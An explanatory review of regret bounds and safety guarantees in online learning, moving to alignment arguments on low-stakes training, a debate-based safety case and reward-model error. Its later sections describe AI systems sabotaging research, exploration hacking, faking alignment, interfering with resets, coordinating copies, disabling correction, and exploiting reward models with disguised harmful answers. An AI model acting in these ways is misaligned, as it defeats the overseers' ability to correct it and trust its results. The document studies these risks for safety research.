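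When an environment can contain traps, Bayes-optimal behaviour can include deliberately risking disaster. In the two-button example, one button gives a reward of 1 forever and the other gives 0 forever. Suppose waiting gives 0.9 each time and the prior assigns a 95% chance to the left button being the safe one. Pressing left earns 0.95 per decision on average, so the Bayes-optimal agent presses it and accepts a 5% chance of getting 0 forever.

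| Behaviour | Chance of entering the trap | Bayesian regret over a million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Wait forever | 0 | 100,000 |
| Press left (Bayes-optimal) | 5% | 50,000 |
| Thompson sampling | 9.5% | 95,000 |

The Bayes-optimal agent's regret grows in proportion to the horizon, even though no policy has lower average regret. Thompson sampling takes a greater risk because it acts as if the world it has drawn were certain. It never waits, because waiting is not the best choice in either world. With probability 0.05, it draws the world in which the right button is safe and presses that button.

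A larger penalty for the trap would change the Bayes-optimal agent's decision, because the agent weights the penalty by an explicit probability of disaster. If the trap gave less than −1 per decision instead of 0, waiting would have the higher average reward and the agent would wait. Thompson sampling would still enter the trap in 9.5% of runs, however large the penalty, because each button remains the best choice in one of the two worlds.

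The penalty needed to stop the agent from pressing the left button depends on the prior. If the prior assigns a one-in-a-million chance that this button is the trap, the agent will press it unless the trap's reward is below about −100,000 per decision. If the prior assigns that possibility zero probability, the agent will press the button whatever the penalty.

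## Guarantees that bound catastrophe itself

A designer who can't trust a penalty or a prior to prevent disaster can try to bound the probability of catastrophe directly. A small average risk is not enough for this. If each of a million decisions carries a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

A longer run gives a learner more opportunities to cause a catastrophe, so its risk per decision has to fall as the horizon T grows. The table shows the chance of at least one catastrophe for three rates of decline.

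| Risk per decision | T = 10,000 | T = 1 million | T = 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√T | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1/T | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 1/T^1.25 | 9.5% | 3.1% | 1.0% |

In the first row, the average risk per decision goes to zero, as it does under a sublinear regret bound, yet a catastrophe is almost certain. The total risk goes to zero only if the average falls faster than 1/T. Subconstant regret requires a learner's extra risk per decision, relative to its comparison policy, to fall that fast.

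### A mentor and a product of survival chances

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues achieve subconstant regret by giving the learner a mentor. At each step the learner sees an input, such as an X-ray, and either chooses an action or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. As before, each payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the learner tries to maximise the product of these chances. Each chance is conditional on survival so far, so the product is the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe even when the risks depend on one another.

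The learner never observes a payoff, because it sees only whether a catastrophe happened. A doctor whose patient survives an operation doesn't find out whether the chance of death was 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000. All the learner's information about risk comes from the mentor's answers.

Regret compares the two on the inputs that the learner meets:

R = ln(product of the mentor's payoffs / product of the learner's payoffs).

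If the products are 0.99 and 0.98, R is about 0.01. The plain difference between the products would be a weaker measure. If the mentor had a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the run and the learner a one-in-a-trillion chance, the difference would be less than 0.000001, but R would be 13.8.

Plaut and colleagues also prove results for additive regret, which sums the differences between the mentor's payoffs and the learner's. When the mentor is perfectly safe, each difference is the learner's chance of causing a catastrophe at that step, and the chance of at least one catastrophe can't exceed the expected sum. An expected additive regret of 0.01 therefore implies P(catastrophe) ≤ 0.01, which is a safety guarantee.

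A learner that always asks has zero regret but never becomes independent. Plaut and colleagues therefore also require the number of questions to be sublinear in T, so that the share of decisions on which the learner asks goes to zero.

### Advice that carries over to similar inputs

To ask less often, the learner has to apply old advice to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization": for a current input x and an earlier input x′,

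|μ(x, advice for x) − μ(x, advice for x′)| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖,

where μ is the payoff and L is a constant. Both payoffs are for the current input, and only the source of the advice differs. In their example, if a doctor can safely ignore a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, ignoring a similar 3.1 mm spot is probably safe too. If L is 0.1 per millimetre, acting on the older advice adds at most 0.01 to the risk. Repeating that even a few hundred times would be disastrous, so a long run requires much closer matches.

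Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with local generalization, any algorithm that asks a sublinear number of questions has unbounded regret in the worst case. This holds even if the inputs are independent random draws and the payoffs never change. The construction, described in an early version of their paper, divides the interval from 0 to 1 into f equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the other's risk rises from zero at the edges to L/(2f) in the middle. The safe action can differ from section to section, so an answer about one section gives no information about the others.

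Suppose L is 1 and the learner asks 10,000 questions in a million decisions. With 20,000 sections, at least half never receive a question, and the learner can only guess in those. It guesses wrong in about 250,000 decisions, each with an average catastrophe risk of 1/80,000. These risks add up to about 3.1, so the learner's chance of surviving the run is about e^−3.1, or 4%. A mentor who knows the safe actions would certainly survive.

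In this example, local generalization keeps any single error from adding more than one in 40,000 to the risk, but the learner makes too many errors. If the number of sections grows faster than the number of questions but more slowly than T, the learner's chance of survival goes to zero.

### When the learner can learn the mentor's policy

The construction works because the mentor's safe actions can follow any pattern. For their positive result, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. They use two standard measures of simplicity from learning theory, both defined for choices between two actions.

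The Littlestone dimension of a class is the smallest number d such that some deterministic learner makes at most d mistakes on any sequence of inputs. This assumes that the learner sees the right action after each decision and that some policy in the class is always right. A class of 1,024 policies has a Littlestone dimension of at most 10, because a learner that follows the majority of the policies that have not yet been wrong eliminates at least half of them with every mistake.

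The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension of a policy class is the largest number of inputs on which its policies can produce every combination of actions. For example, the class of policies that treat a spot if it is larger than some threshold has a VC dimension of 1. These policies can produce either action on a single spot, but under no threshold would a doctor treat the smaller of two spots and ignore the larger.

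The Littlestone dimension of the same class is infinite. An opponent who controls the inputs can always present a spot whose size lies between the largest harmless one and the smallest dangerous one seen so far. Either answer is still possible, so the opponent can make the learner wrong every time.

Smoothed inputs prevent this strategy. The opponent now chooses a probability distribution for each input, and no set of inputs may be more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be under a uniform distribution. With σ = 0.01, the next input has at most a one in 10,000 chance of falling in a gap that covers one-millionth of the range.

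The positive theorem assumes that local generalization holds and that the mentor's class has either a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension with smoothed inputs. Under these assumptions, there is an algorithm for which both the regret and the share of rounds in which it asks the mentor a question go to zero as T grows. Either condition on the class also makes sublinear regret possible in ordinary online learning, where catastrophe can't happen.

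### How the learner decides when to ask

One of the algorithm's two parts is an ordinary online learner that proposes an action at each step. It keeps a weight for every candidate policy and occasionally queries the mentor, at random steps. After each answer, it reduces the weight of every policy whose action differed from the mentor's.

The other part checks the proposed action. It finds the closest earlier input where this check led the learner to ask the mentor and the mentor chose that action. If that input is more than ε away, the learner asks again and copies the answer. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

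The online learner limits how often the action differs from the mentor's, but without the check, any of these errors could be fatal. The check limits the extra risk of each error to L·ε, because the mentor has recommended the same action for an input within ε of the current one. It doesn't limit the number of errors, so an agent using only the check could make one at every step. Together, the learner and the check limit regret to the number of errors times L·ε.

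Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues generalise this argument in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* and give convenient formulas. For a class with Littlestone dimension d and an average of k random questions, the learner makes at most d·T/k errors on average, so expected additive regret is at most

L·ε·d·T/k.

If each input has n features, Plaut and colleagues set ε = T^(−1/(n+1)) and k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The bound then becomes L·d·T^(−1/(2n+2)).

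In the X-ray example with one feature, the size of the spot varies over a range of 10 mm. The mentor is perfectly safe, and L is 0.1 per millimetre. The class contains 1,024 policies, so d is at most 10.

| | T = 10,000 | T = 1 million | T = 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest accepted distance ε | 0.01 mm | 0.001 mm | 0.0001 mm |
| Bound on average number of errors | 100 | 316 | 1,000 |
| Bound on extra risk per error | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
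| Bound on P(catastrophe) | 10% | 3.2% | 1% |
| Share of decisions with a question, ignoring constants | 31% | 5% | 1.2% |

As the horizon grows, the permitted number of errors rises, but the extra risk per error falls faster. Total regret can therefore go to zero as the horizon grows, even though, with a perfectly safe mentor, it can never fall during a run. A learner with a longer horizon uses a smaller ε from the start, so it is more careful with its first decisions.

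This works only if the learner is given the horizon in advance. A standard way around the requirement is to restart the learner with a horizon of 1,000, then 2,000, then 4,000 and so on. Plaut and colleagues suggest this, but it can't preserve subconstant regret. The total includes the risk taken in the first block, so its bound approaches a constant instead of zero.

With smoothed inputs and a finite VC dimension, the factor d in the regret bound becomes d·log T + 1/σ, up to a constant. The exponent doesn't change, and it makes the method very slow when inputs have many features. With ten features and the same L and d, the bound for a million decisions is 53%, even though the learner asks at random on more than half of them. The bound reaches 1% only after 10⁴⁴ decisions. Plaut and colleagues attribute this to how many questions it takes to cover a space with many dimensions, and expect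 that examples collected beforehand could reduce that number.

### A safe mentor and a reliable sense of the unfamiliar

The learner is only as safe as its mentor. A mentor with a one-in-a-million risk of causing a catastrophe per decision has a 63% chance of causing one over a million decisions, and a learner with zero regret has the same chance. Plaut and colleagues argue that a high-stakes application needs a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor exists.

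The learner must also recognise unfamiliar inputs. It needs accurate distances between the current input and earlier ones, though it doesn't need to know L or the features that make two inputs similar. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has yet built. If the risk of a spot rises abruptly at 3 mm, a measure based on size alone violates the assumption, because it treats spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm as similar even though their risks differ sharply.

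An experiment with the computer game CoinRun shows how difficult it can be to detect unfamiliar inputs. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes an agent that learned to play levels with a coin at the right-hand end and collected it about 95% of the time. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. Plaut and his co-authors then let the agent hand control to a mentor and compared several rules for when to do so. Some established detection methods did no better than asking for help at random at the start of a level.

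Two simpler rules did best. Under one, the agent asked for help when its preferred action had a low probability. Under the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every step, so it tends to call the mentor when a level is taking a long time. According to Plaut, this second rule works only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. Where the wrong goal is dangerous, help could arrive too late.

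The theorem also applies only to a learner that follows the algorithm. Plaut accepts that a misaligned AI system would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. He proposes these requests as part of training an aligned system, not as a way to catch a misaligned one after deployment.

### When actions change the state

The model so far compares the learner with the mentor on the learner's own inputs. Like external regret, it does not account for the different inputs that the mentor's actions could have led to. Suppose a robotic vehicle turns safely onto an icy road where even the mentor would probably crash. Its regret can be zero even though the mentor would never have taken that road.

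*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* closes this gap by comparing separate runs of the learner and the mentor. Both start in the same state and follow their own paths, and regret is the difference between their expected total rewards. The environment may contain traps and infinitely many states, and the learner never returns to the start. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization for the transitions, which means that using advice from a similar state changes the probability of reaching any set of next states by at most a constant L times the distance between the two states.

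Under these assumptions and the same conditions on the mentor's class, the same algorithm has sublinear regret and queries the mentor a sublinear number of times. Both bounds grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to logarithmic factors. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such regret guarantee for environments with irreversible actions and infinitely many states.

The proof separates regret into the loss from being in worse states than the mentor and the loss from taking worse actions in those states. Let ρ be the bound on additive regret from the previous model, which is 0.032 in the X-ray example with a million decisions. The learner's and mentor's probabilities of being in any given set of states can differ by at most about ρ. With rewards between 0 and 1, this difference can lower the total reward by at most ρ·T, or about 31,600. The learner's errors add at most 316, so total regret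 is at most about 31,900.

This bound is 16 times the running bound of 2,000, but it holds even with traps. If the mentor gets a reward of 1 at every decision and a trap gives 0 forever, the learner's chance of entering the trap in the first half of the run is at most 31,900/500,000, or 6.4%. This regret bound limits the chance of catastrophe because the mentor supplies information that an unaided learner lacks.

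The learner imitates the mentor and never observes the reward, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the learner will outperform the mentor. Kosoy's delegative method can outperform its mentor but requires finite numbers of states and hypotheses. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It assumes that the learner can observe the full state and knows the class that contains the mentor's policy, and it requires a lot of preparatory computation.

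### Abstaining when nobody can help

Giving every deployed system a human mentor may be impractical. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) replaces the mentor with the option to do nothing. At each step the learner sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to an existing policy. Committing can earn at most 1, but its losses have no limit. The learner observes a noisy reward when it commits and learns nothing about the policy when it abstains.

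The analysis treats one input, the origin, as completely familiar and assumes that committing there is beneficial on average. The expected reward for committing can change by at most L per unit of distance, so committing at an input 5 units from the origin can't have an expected loss of more than 5L.

Two impossibility results show why caution is necessary and what it can't achieve. The first shows that if the inputs' average distance from the origin is infinite, any algorithm that always commits at its first step has infinite expected regret for some reward function. Standard bandit algorithms run this risk because they begin by trying every action.

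In the second, every input lies at distance T. Committing always earns 1 under one possible reward function and always loses L·T − 1 under another. A learner that never commits has regret T under the first function, and one that commits even once has regret of at least L·T − 1 under the second. The learner can't tell which function it faces without committing, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

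Liaw and Plaut obtain a positive result for inputs that are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Their algorithm always abstains if an input is more than about ln T from the origin. It divides the region inside this radius into small cubes and commits in each one until the results show that the average reward there is negative. Its expected regret is at most of order

(L + s²)·T^((n+1)/(n+2))·(ln T)^(n+1) + T·P(distance ≥ ln T),

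where s measures the noise in the rewards. The last term is the cost of abstaining on inputs that might have been profitable. It grows more slowly than T because a larger and larger share of inputs falls inside the radius.

The guarantee takes a long time to become useful. A learner that always abstains has regret of at most T, because committing earns at most 1 each time. With one feature, L + s² = 1 and no inputs outside the radius, the bound falls below T only after about 25 million decisions, ignoring constants.

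The algorithm also allows larger losses when there is more time to recover from them. For a million decisions the radius is about 13.8, so with L = 1 a commitment can have an expected loss of up to about 13.8. For a trillion decisions the limit is about 27.6, which allows an expected loss of 20 that the shorter run would rule out. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that every error in their model stops being catastrophic once the horizon is long enough. A user who can't accept a loss of 20 at any horizon would have to fix the radius, and then regret could grow linearly if committing is profitable outside it.

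### Constraints on reward and cost

Other researchers keep the usual goal of high reward and add a safety constraint. The protection depends on whether the constraint applies to a total, an average or each decision.

*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) considers a company that already has an acceptable default action. At every point, the learner's total reward must be at least a fraction 1 − α of what the default would have earned. With α = 0.1 and a default treatment that cures 60% of patients, the learner may produce up to 60 fewer recoveries than the default after 1,000 patients, and up to 60,000 fewer after a million.

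The constraint holds throughout the run, but it applies to the running total, so good decisions early on allow worse ones later. A learner could use the default for 900,000 patients and then give the next 100,000 a treatment that never works. Its total of 540,000 recoveries would still be exactly 90% of the default's. This is a reasonable guarantee for a company's revenue, but it doesn't protect each patient.

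In a constrained Markov decision process, every policy has an expected cost as well as an expected reward, and the cost of an episode must stay below a limit. Researchers measure a learner's violations over many episodes in two ways:

with cancellation: Σ (cost − limit)

without cancellation: Σ max(0, cost − limit).

Suppose the limit is 1 and a learner alternates between policies with expected costs of 0 and 2. After a million episodes, the first sum is 0 and the second is 500,000. The learner has broken the limit in half the episodes, but in the first sum the safe episodes cancel out the unsafe ones.

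Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) distinguish these measures in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*. They prove sublinear bounds without cancellation for methods that solve a full planning problem before each episode. Primal-dual methods need less computation and adjust the policy and a penalty on cost step by step, but the paper's bounds for them allow cancellation. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) gave a primal-dual method with a sublinear bound without cancellation.

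Even when episodes below the limit can't offset those above it, the bound still applies only to the total violation across episodes. A bound of 2√T over T episodes therefore allows 2,000 of a million episodes to exceed the limit by 1. The limit also applies to each episode's expected cost. If the cost is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, every episode can meet a limit of one in a million, and the chance of at least one catastrophe in a million episodes can still be 63%.

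Some methods keep the expected cost below the limit in every episode, with high probability. Plaut and colleagues cite two examples, *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) and *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024). Both assume regular resets, observable costs and a starting policy that satisfies the constraint by some margin.

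That spare room pays for exploration. Suppose that the limit is 0.1, the safe policy costs 0.05 and no policy costs more than 1. The learner can then choose an arbitrary policy with a probability of about 5% at the start of each episode, because the expected cost is still

0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.1.

The constraint holds on average even if the arbitrary policy always causes the maximum harm. When that harm is a catastrophe, the constraint allows almost no exploration. Keeping the total chance of catastrophe below 1% over a million episodes would require limiting it to about one in 100 million per episode. Even if the safe policy had no risk, the learner could use the arbitrary policy for only 0.01 episodes on average in the whole run.

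Stage-wise methods come closest to the safety guarantee, because they require every decision to satisfy the constraint with high probability over the whole run. The best known is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. It starts from settings the user knows are safe and measures a safety score, which must stay above a threshold. It then uses the smoothness of the score to infer which neighbouring settings must also be safe.

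Suppose a dose of 10 mg scores 0.3 above the threshold and the score changes by at most 0.1 per milligram. Every dose up to 13 mg is then safe. If a test at 13 mg scores 0.2 above the threshold, the safe range extends to 15 mg. When measurements are noisy, the learner uses the lower end of a confidence interval instead of the measured score.

SafeOpt needs a known safe starting point, because without one the first test could be fatal. It also can't cross an unsafe region. If doses from 16 to 20 mg are dangerous and 25 mg is best, it never tests 25 mg, and its regret relative to the best dose may grow linearly. The score also has to change measurably before doses become dangerous, so a harm that appears abruptly violates the smoothness assumption.

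*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) replaces the smoothness assumption with a linear model. The learner first tries random actions from a set known to be safe and uses the results to estimate the model. After that, it chooses only actions that are safe under every model still consistent with the data. Both methods can limit the probability of ever breaking the constraint to a chosen δ, but only if their assumptions about the safety score are true.

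| Approach | What the guarantee limits | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a mentor, Plaut and colleagues | Total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor; goes to zero as T grows | Very safe mentor, local generalization, learnable mentor policy, accurate distances |
| Asking a mentor when actions change the state, Plaut and colleagues | Total reward lost compared with the mentor; sublinear even with traps | The same, with local generalization for transitions |
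| Abstaining, Liaw and Plaut | Total regret when losses are unbounded; sublinear | Abstaining is always safe, rewards change gradually, inputs come from one fixed distribution |
| Conservative bandits | Shortfall of total reward below a baseline, at every point in the run | Known default action, bounded rewards |
| Constrained decision processes, with cancellation | Net sum of violations; sublinear | Resets, bounded and observable costs |
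| Constrained decision processes, without cancellation | Sum of all violations; sublinear | Resets, bounded and observable costs |
| Constrained decision processes, no violations | Expected cost of every episode | The same, plus a known safe policy with room to spare |
| Stage-wise safety | Chance that any decision ever breaks the constraint; at most δ | Known safe starting point, safety score that is smooth or linear |

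## Alignment arguments that rest on a low average error rate

Guarantees that directly limit catastrophe need a mentor, a safe starting point or some other source of outside knowledge. Some AI alignment researchers instead look for settings where a few mistakes can't do serious harm. An ordinary regret bound could support a safety argument in such settings, as long as the training signal rewards the right behaviour.

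### Low-stakes alignment

Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions. Only the system's average behaviour over long periods matters, and developers can retrain it many times within such a period. If new kinds of input make the system behave badly, developers train it on those inputs, and the losses in the meantime are small.

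In his formal version, ρ is the most that one decision can change the expected total value of a run, assuming every later decision is aligned, and k is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining catches up. The product ρk therefore limits the damage the system can do before it learns from a mistake. The goal is to keep the system's total value over T decisions within order ρk√T of an aligned model's.

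The argument first splits the total shortfall into a loss for each decision, just as regret in a Markov decision process is a sum of gaps. If an aligned model would achieve an average value of 1, and the system's first decision lowers the average value that aligned behaviour could still achieve to 0.98, that decision loses 0.02.

If developers could measure each loss exactly, they could train the system to reduce it. For k = 1, Christiano relies on a standard result about stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts a model in the direction that reduces its loss. When the loss is convex, so that any local minimum is also a global minimum, the method's regret is at most order ρ√T. He considers larger values of k basically the same.

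The aligned model follows its own path in this comparison, so the shortfall includes lasting damage, as policy regret does. Traps still count, and they make ρ large. Ignoring constants, the bound has the following sizes for a million decisions and a total value of 1.

| Most that one decision can matter (ρ) | Decisions before retraining catches up (k) | ρk√T |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 0.001 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 0.1 |
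| 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | 1 (no information) |
| 10⁻³ | 100 | 100 (no information) |
| 1 | 100 | 100,000 (no information) |

With ρ = 10⁻⁶ and k = 100, the system loses at most a tenth of the total value. With ρ = 10⁻³, faster retraining can't make the bound useful, because even k = 1 allows the system to lose all the value. Slow retraining can also make the bound useless when every decision is minor. If no decision can lose more than a millionth of the total, the bound for k = 1,000 still allows a total loss, which a million such decisions couldn't exceed anyway.

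These figures assume that someone evaluates every decision. Christiano notes that evaluating only a random fraction of decisions raises the regret bound in inverse proportion to that fraction. If reviewers check one decision in ten, a bound of 0.1 becomes 1.

The proof doesn't cover neural networks because their losses aren't convex. Christiano expects a similar bound to hold for them in practice, at least relative to the best model that training can find, and he thinks the experiments he knows of are broadly consistent with this. He adds that any weakness of gradient descent should hurt aligned and unaligned models alike. That is a reason to think aligned systems can compete with unaligned ones, but it doesn't by itself limit harm. If training can't find an aligned model, the best model it can find may still be dangerous.

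Developers also can't measure the true loss from each decision, because it may depend on facts that nobody learns for years. Christiano therefore suggests the weaker goal of doing as well as the aligned model in expectation, given what people currently believe.

He doesn't expect the low-stakes assumption to hold for the full alignment problem. He divides that problem roughly into low-stakes alignment and handling catastrophes, and starts with the first because it is easier to define. He describes the harder case as a model that fails by dismantling the mechanism meant to correct it. Retraining then never catches up, so no finite k applies.

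### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is a structured argument from the available evidence that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by producing false results that people can't easily check.

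The proposed safeguard is to train the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a simulated human judge decides which is right, and training rewards the systems accordingly. If honest answers win, the agent should learn to give them.

In the proposed deployment, the agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it work for perhaps 12 hours on a task that would take people one or two weeks, and receive something like a research paper. They then reset the data centre. The safety case has four key claims, in which ε′ is the error rate after training and ε is a somewhat higher limit for deployment.

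| Key claim | Proposed support | One way it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent has learned to play the debate game nearly as well as possible | Training has converged, and the agent isn't avoiding strategies that would earn high reward | The agent deliberately leaves some of those strategies untried |
| 2. An agent that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases | A proof about the debate rules and tests of human judgement | The judges share a systematic bias |
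| 3. The error rate stays below ε during deployment | Online training, which continues while the agent works | Updates come too slowly |
| 4. An error rate of ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome | An analysis of how many bad actions such an outcome requires | Errors from separate projects add up |

The first claim depends on evidence that nobody yet knows how to obtain reliably. A model might avoid some strong arguments to keep training from reinforcing them, which is called exploration hacking. Training could then appear to have converged even though better play remained possible. Buhl and colleagues list several ideas for detecting this, such as training one debater further while the other stays fixed and checking whether the fixed one loses its advantage.

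For the second claim, they compare debate with an imaginary process that would examine every possible argument and counterargument, which would take far too much computation to run. They can't compare the agent's answers with correct ones because the method is meant for questions whose answers people can't check. The claim then requires that debate give nearly the same answers as the imaginary process and that this process usually be right.

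A dishonest debater can threaten the first part with an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither side can find with realistic computing power. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes rules to deal with this. A prover divides a question into smaller claims, an estimator assigns each claim a probability, and the prover chooses which claim to debate further. For the method to be useful, conclusions mustn't depend on tiny changes in these probabilities. Safety doesn't require this stability, because an honest estimator can defeat a dishonest prover's incorrect argument without it.

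The second part is vulnerable to errors in judgement. Random errors should average out over training, but systematic ones don't. A debater might also use a word with different meanings in different smaller claims, and a judge who sees only one of those claims would miss the inconsistency. Buhl and colleagues report some experiments in which debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information the judges lacked. So far, this result hasn't carried over to settings where that advantage is small or absent.

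### Counting errors against a threshold

Online training supports the third claim by applying the same pressure towards honesty in deployment as in training. Debates evaluate every action, and the agent is retrained every k steps. The fourth claim is about how the number of remaining errors compares with Z, the smallest number of bad actions that can cause an unacceptable outcome.

Suppose the agent takes a million actions with an error rate of ε = 0.001. That leaves

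1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 errors,

which is acceptable only if Z is larger than 1,000. If ε is a strict limit on the fraction of errors in every run, Z = 1,001 is enough. If it is only an average over runs, some runs may contain many more errors. Markov's inequality then limits the chance of reaching Z errors to 1,000/Z, so even Z = 10,000 leaves a possible risk of 10%. Buhl and colleagues recommend using probability distributions for the error rate and Z in a real safety case.

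Resetting the data centre reduces the number of errors that can combine. If the million actions consist of 100 separate projects with 10,000 actions each, the average project contains 10 errors. With Z = 50, that is too few to cause an unacceptable outcome, but the projects together contain 1,000. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the reset, or that its copies might coordinate without communicating because they share the same underlying model.

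Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much harm as a maximally competent adversary could do with it. This is stricter than assuming that errors are random, and it is appropriate if the agent might save its errors for the cases where they matter most. The assumption is too pessimistic if judges usually catch the most serious mistakes. Buhl and colleagues consider this plausible but haven't shown it.

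A limit on the total number of errors can establish safety in some cases where Christiano's bound does not. Suppose that the first 1,000 errors do no harm and the next one destroys everything. After 1,000 errors, a single decision can destroy all the value, so ρ equals 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. The agent is still safe if it can never make more than 1,000 errors.

Buhl and colleagues also give a continuous version of their claim, with a regret bound of order

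ρk√T + ρε′T.

With ρ = 10⁻⁶, k = 100, ε′ = 0.001 and a million decisions, the first term is 0.1 and the second is 0.001. But the second term grows in proportion to T, so the bound is no longer sublinear. The two terms are equal at ten billion decisions, and beyond that the errors remaining from debate training dominate. More online training with the same debate rules and judges doesn't remove these errors.

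A low overall error rate can also hide a high rate in particular situations. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes a simulated policy that learns from experience in which situations people reward it for carrying out a task. After 20,000 rounds, its regret was about one-fifteenth of the lowest regret achievable by a fixed linear policy. Yet in one run, it committed more violations than the best-fitting fixed policy in 20 of the 60 situations where people never reward the task.

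Rare situations provide little experience and contribute little to the average error rate. After J encounters with such a situation, the learned policy still carries out the task with probability 1/(J + 2), which is 10% after 8 encounters and 1% after 98. If a rare situation is also dangerous, the average understates the risk.

### High-stakes settings and automated research

Buhl and colleagues state that the third and fourth of their four key claims fail in a high-stakes setting. The third fails because developers can't wait for online training to correct a mistake, so they would need other evidence that the agent hadn't merely pretended to be aligned during training. The fourth fails by definition, because a high-stakes setting is one where a few errors can cause an unacceptable outcome. Buhl and colleagues think the low-stakes assumption probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman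 systems.

Buhl and colleagues still see a use for the argument, because some important work may be low-stakes under careful conditions. An early system with roughly human-level abilities might help with the alignment research needed to make later, more dangerous systems safe. Parts of the method might also extend to high-stakes settings. For example, the agent could propose many actions and have them evaluated through debate before it carries one out. They are far from confident that this will work, and they conclude that the overall argument isn't strong with current techniques.

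*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that alignment research is low-stakes. Much of this research consists of tasks that are hard to supervise, and the paper argues that AI systems would make more undetected, systematic errors on them than human researchers do. Developers could then rely on flawed results and deploy a misaligned system. A single false paper about the safety of a new model could matter more than thousands of routine results, even if the agent that wrote it runs in an offline data centre and has few direct ways to cause harm.

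Buhl and colleagues propose an additional check for this reason. A separately trained version of the model debates the finished paper several times, and developers use the paper only if it passes every time. If a false paper had an independent 10% chance of passing each debate, its chance of passing three in a row would be 0.1%. But a paper whose flaw exploits a weakness in the debate rules or the judges could pass all three for the same reason, so repetition would help much less.

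### Low error in a learned reward

Low stakes don't guarantee a good outcome if the training signal is wrong. Christiano imagines a world where safeguards split every major change into tiny steps spread over thousands of days. An AI system could still do enormous harm if people approved the steps because they didn't understand them. Its regret, measured by their approval, could stay low throughout.

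Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model may be accurate on its training data, but the second step can lead the language model to produce answers that were rare in that data.

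In a 2025 ICML paper, Lukas Fluri and colleagues prove that a low average error in the reward model doesn't guarantee low regret. They scale regret so that the best policy has a regret of 0 and the worst has 1. Let e be the permitted average error of the reward model, as a fraction of the range of true rewards. Suppose a bad policy has a regret of at least L, and the situations and actions it produces have a total probability below e in the training data. Then some reward model with an average error of at most e makes this policy optimal.

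The proof constructs a reward model that is correct everywhere except on the rare situations and actions, where it gives a very high reward. Suppose that a chatbot should refuse dangerous requests, with a true reward of 1 for a refusal and 0 for a harmful answer. One of the paper's examples is a harmful answer with a cat emoji in place of every space. If such answers make up one in 2,000 training examples and the reward model wrongly gives them 1.5, the average error is

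1.5/2,000 = 0.00075.

The reward model would pass a test requiring an average error below 0.001. A chatbot trained to maximise the reward model's score would answer every dangerous request in this style, which gives the chatbot a regret of 1, the worst possible.

A stricter test can prevent this in principle. If the training data give every combination of situation and action a positive probability, a small enough error guarantees low regret. Fluri and colleagues show how small it has to be:

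e < ((1 − γ)/√2)·(range of J/range of R)·D_min·L,

where γ is the discount factor, R is the true reward, J is the total discounted reward of a policy and D_min is the probability of the rarest combination in the data. The first two factors together are at most about 0.71. If the rarest combination has a probability of one in a billion and regret must stay below 0.1, the average error has to be less than about one 14-billionth of the reward range. This requirement is within a factor of √2 of the best possible.

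Collecting different data doesn't always help. If there are at least 1/e bad policies and no two share any combination of situation and action, no distribution of training data is safe. With e = 0.001, a thousand such policies are enough, because their probabilities in the data can't all exceed 0.001. Fluri and colleagues argue that this condition isn't unusual for a chatbot that can give harmful answers in many styles.

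RLHF usually penalizes the language model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Fluri and colleagues prove that this penalty doesn't remove the problem if, for every prompt, the earlier version gives some bad answer a low enough probability. They expect real language models to meet this condition because these models put most of their probability on a tiny fraction of possible answers.

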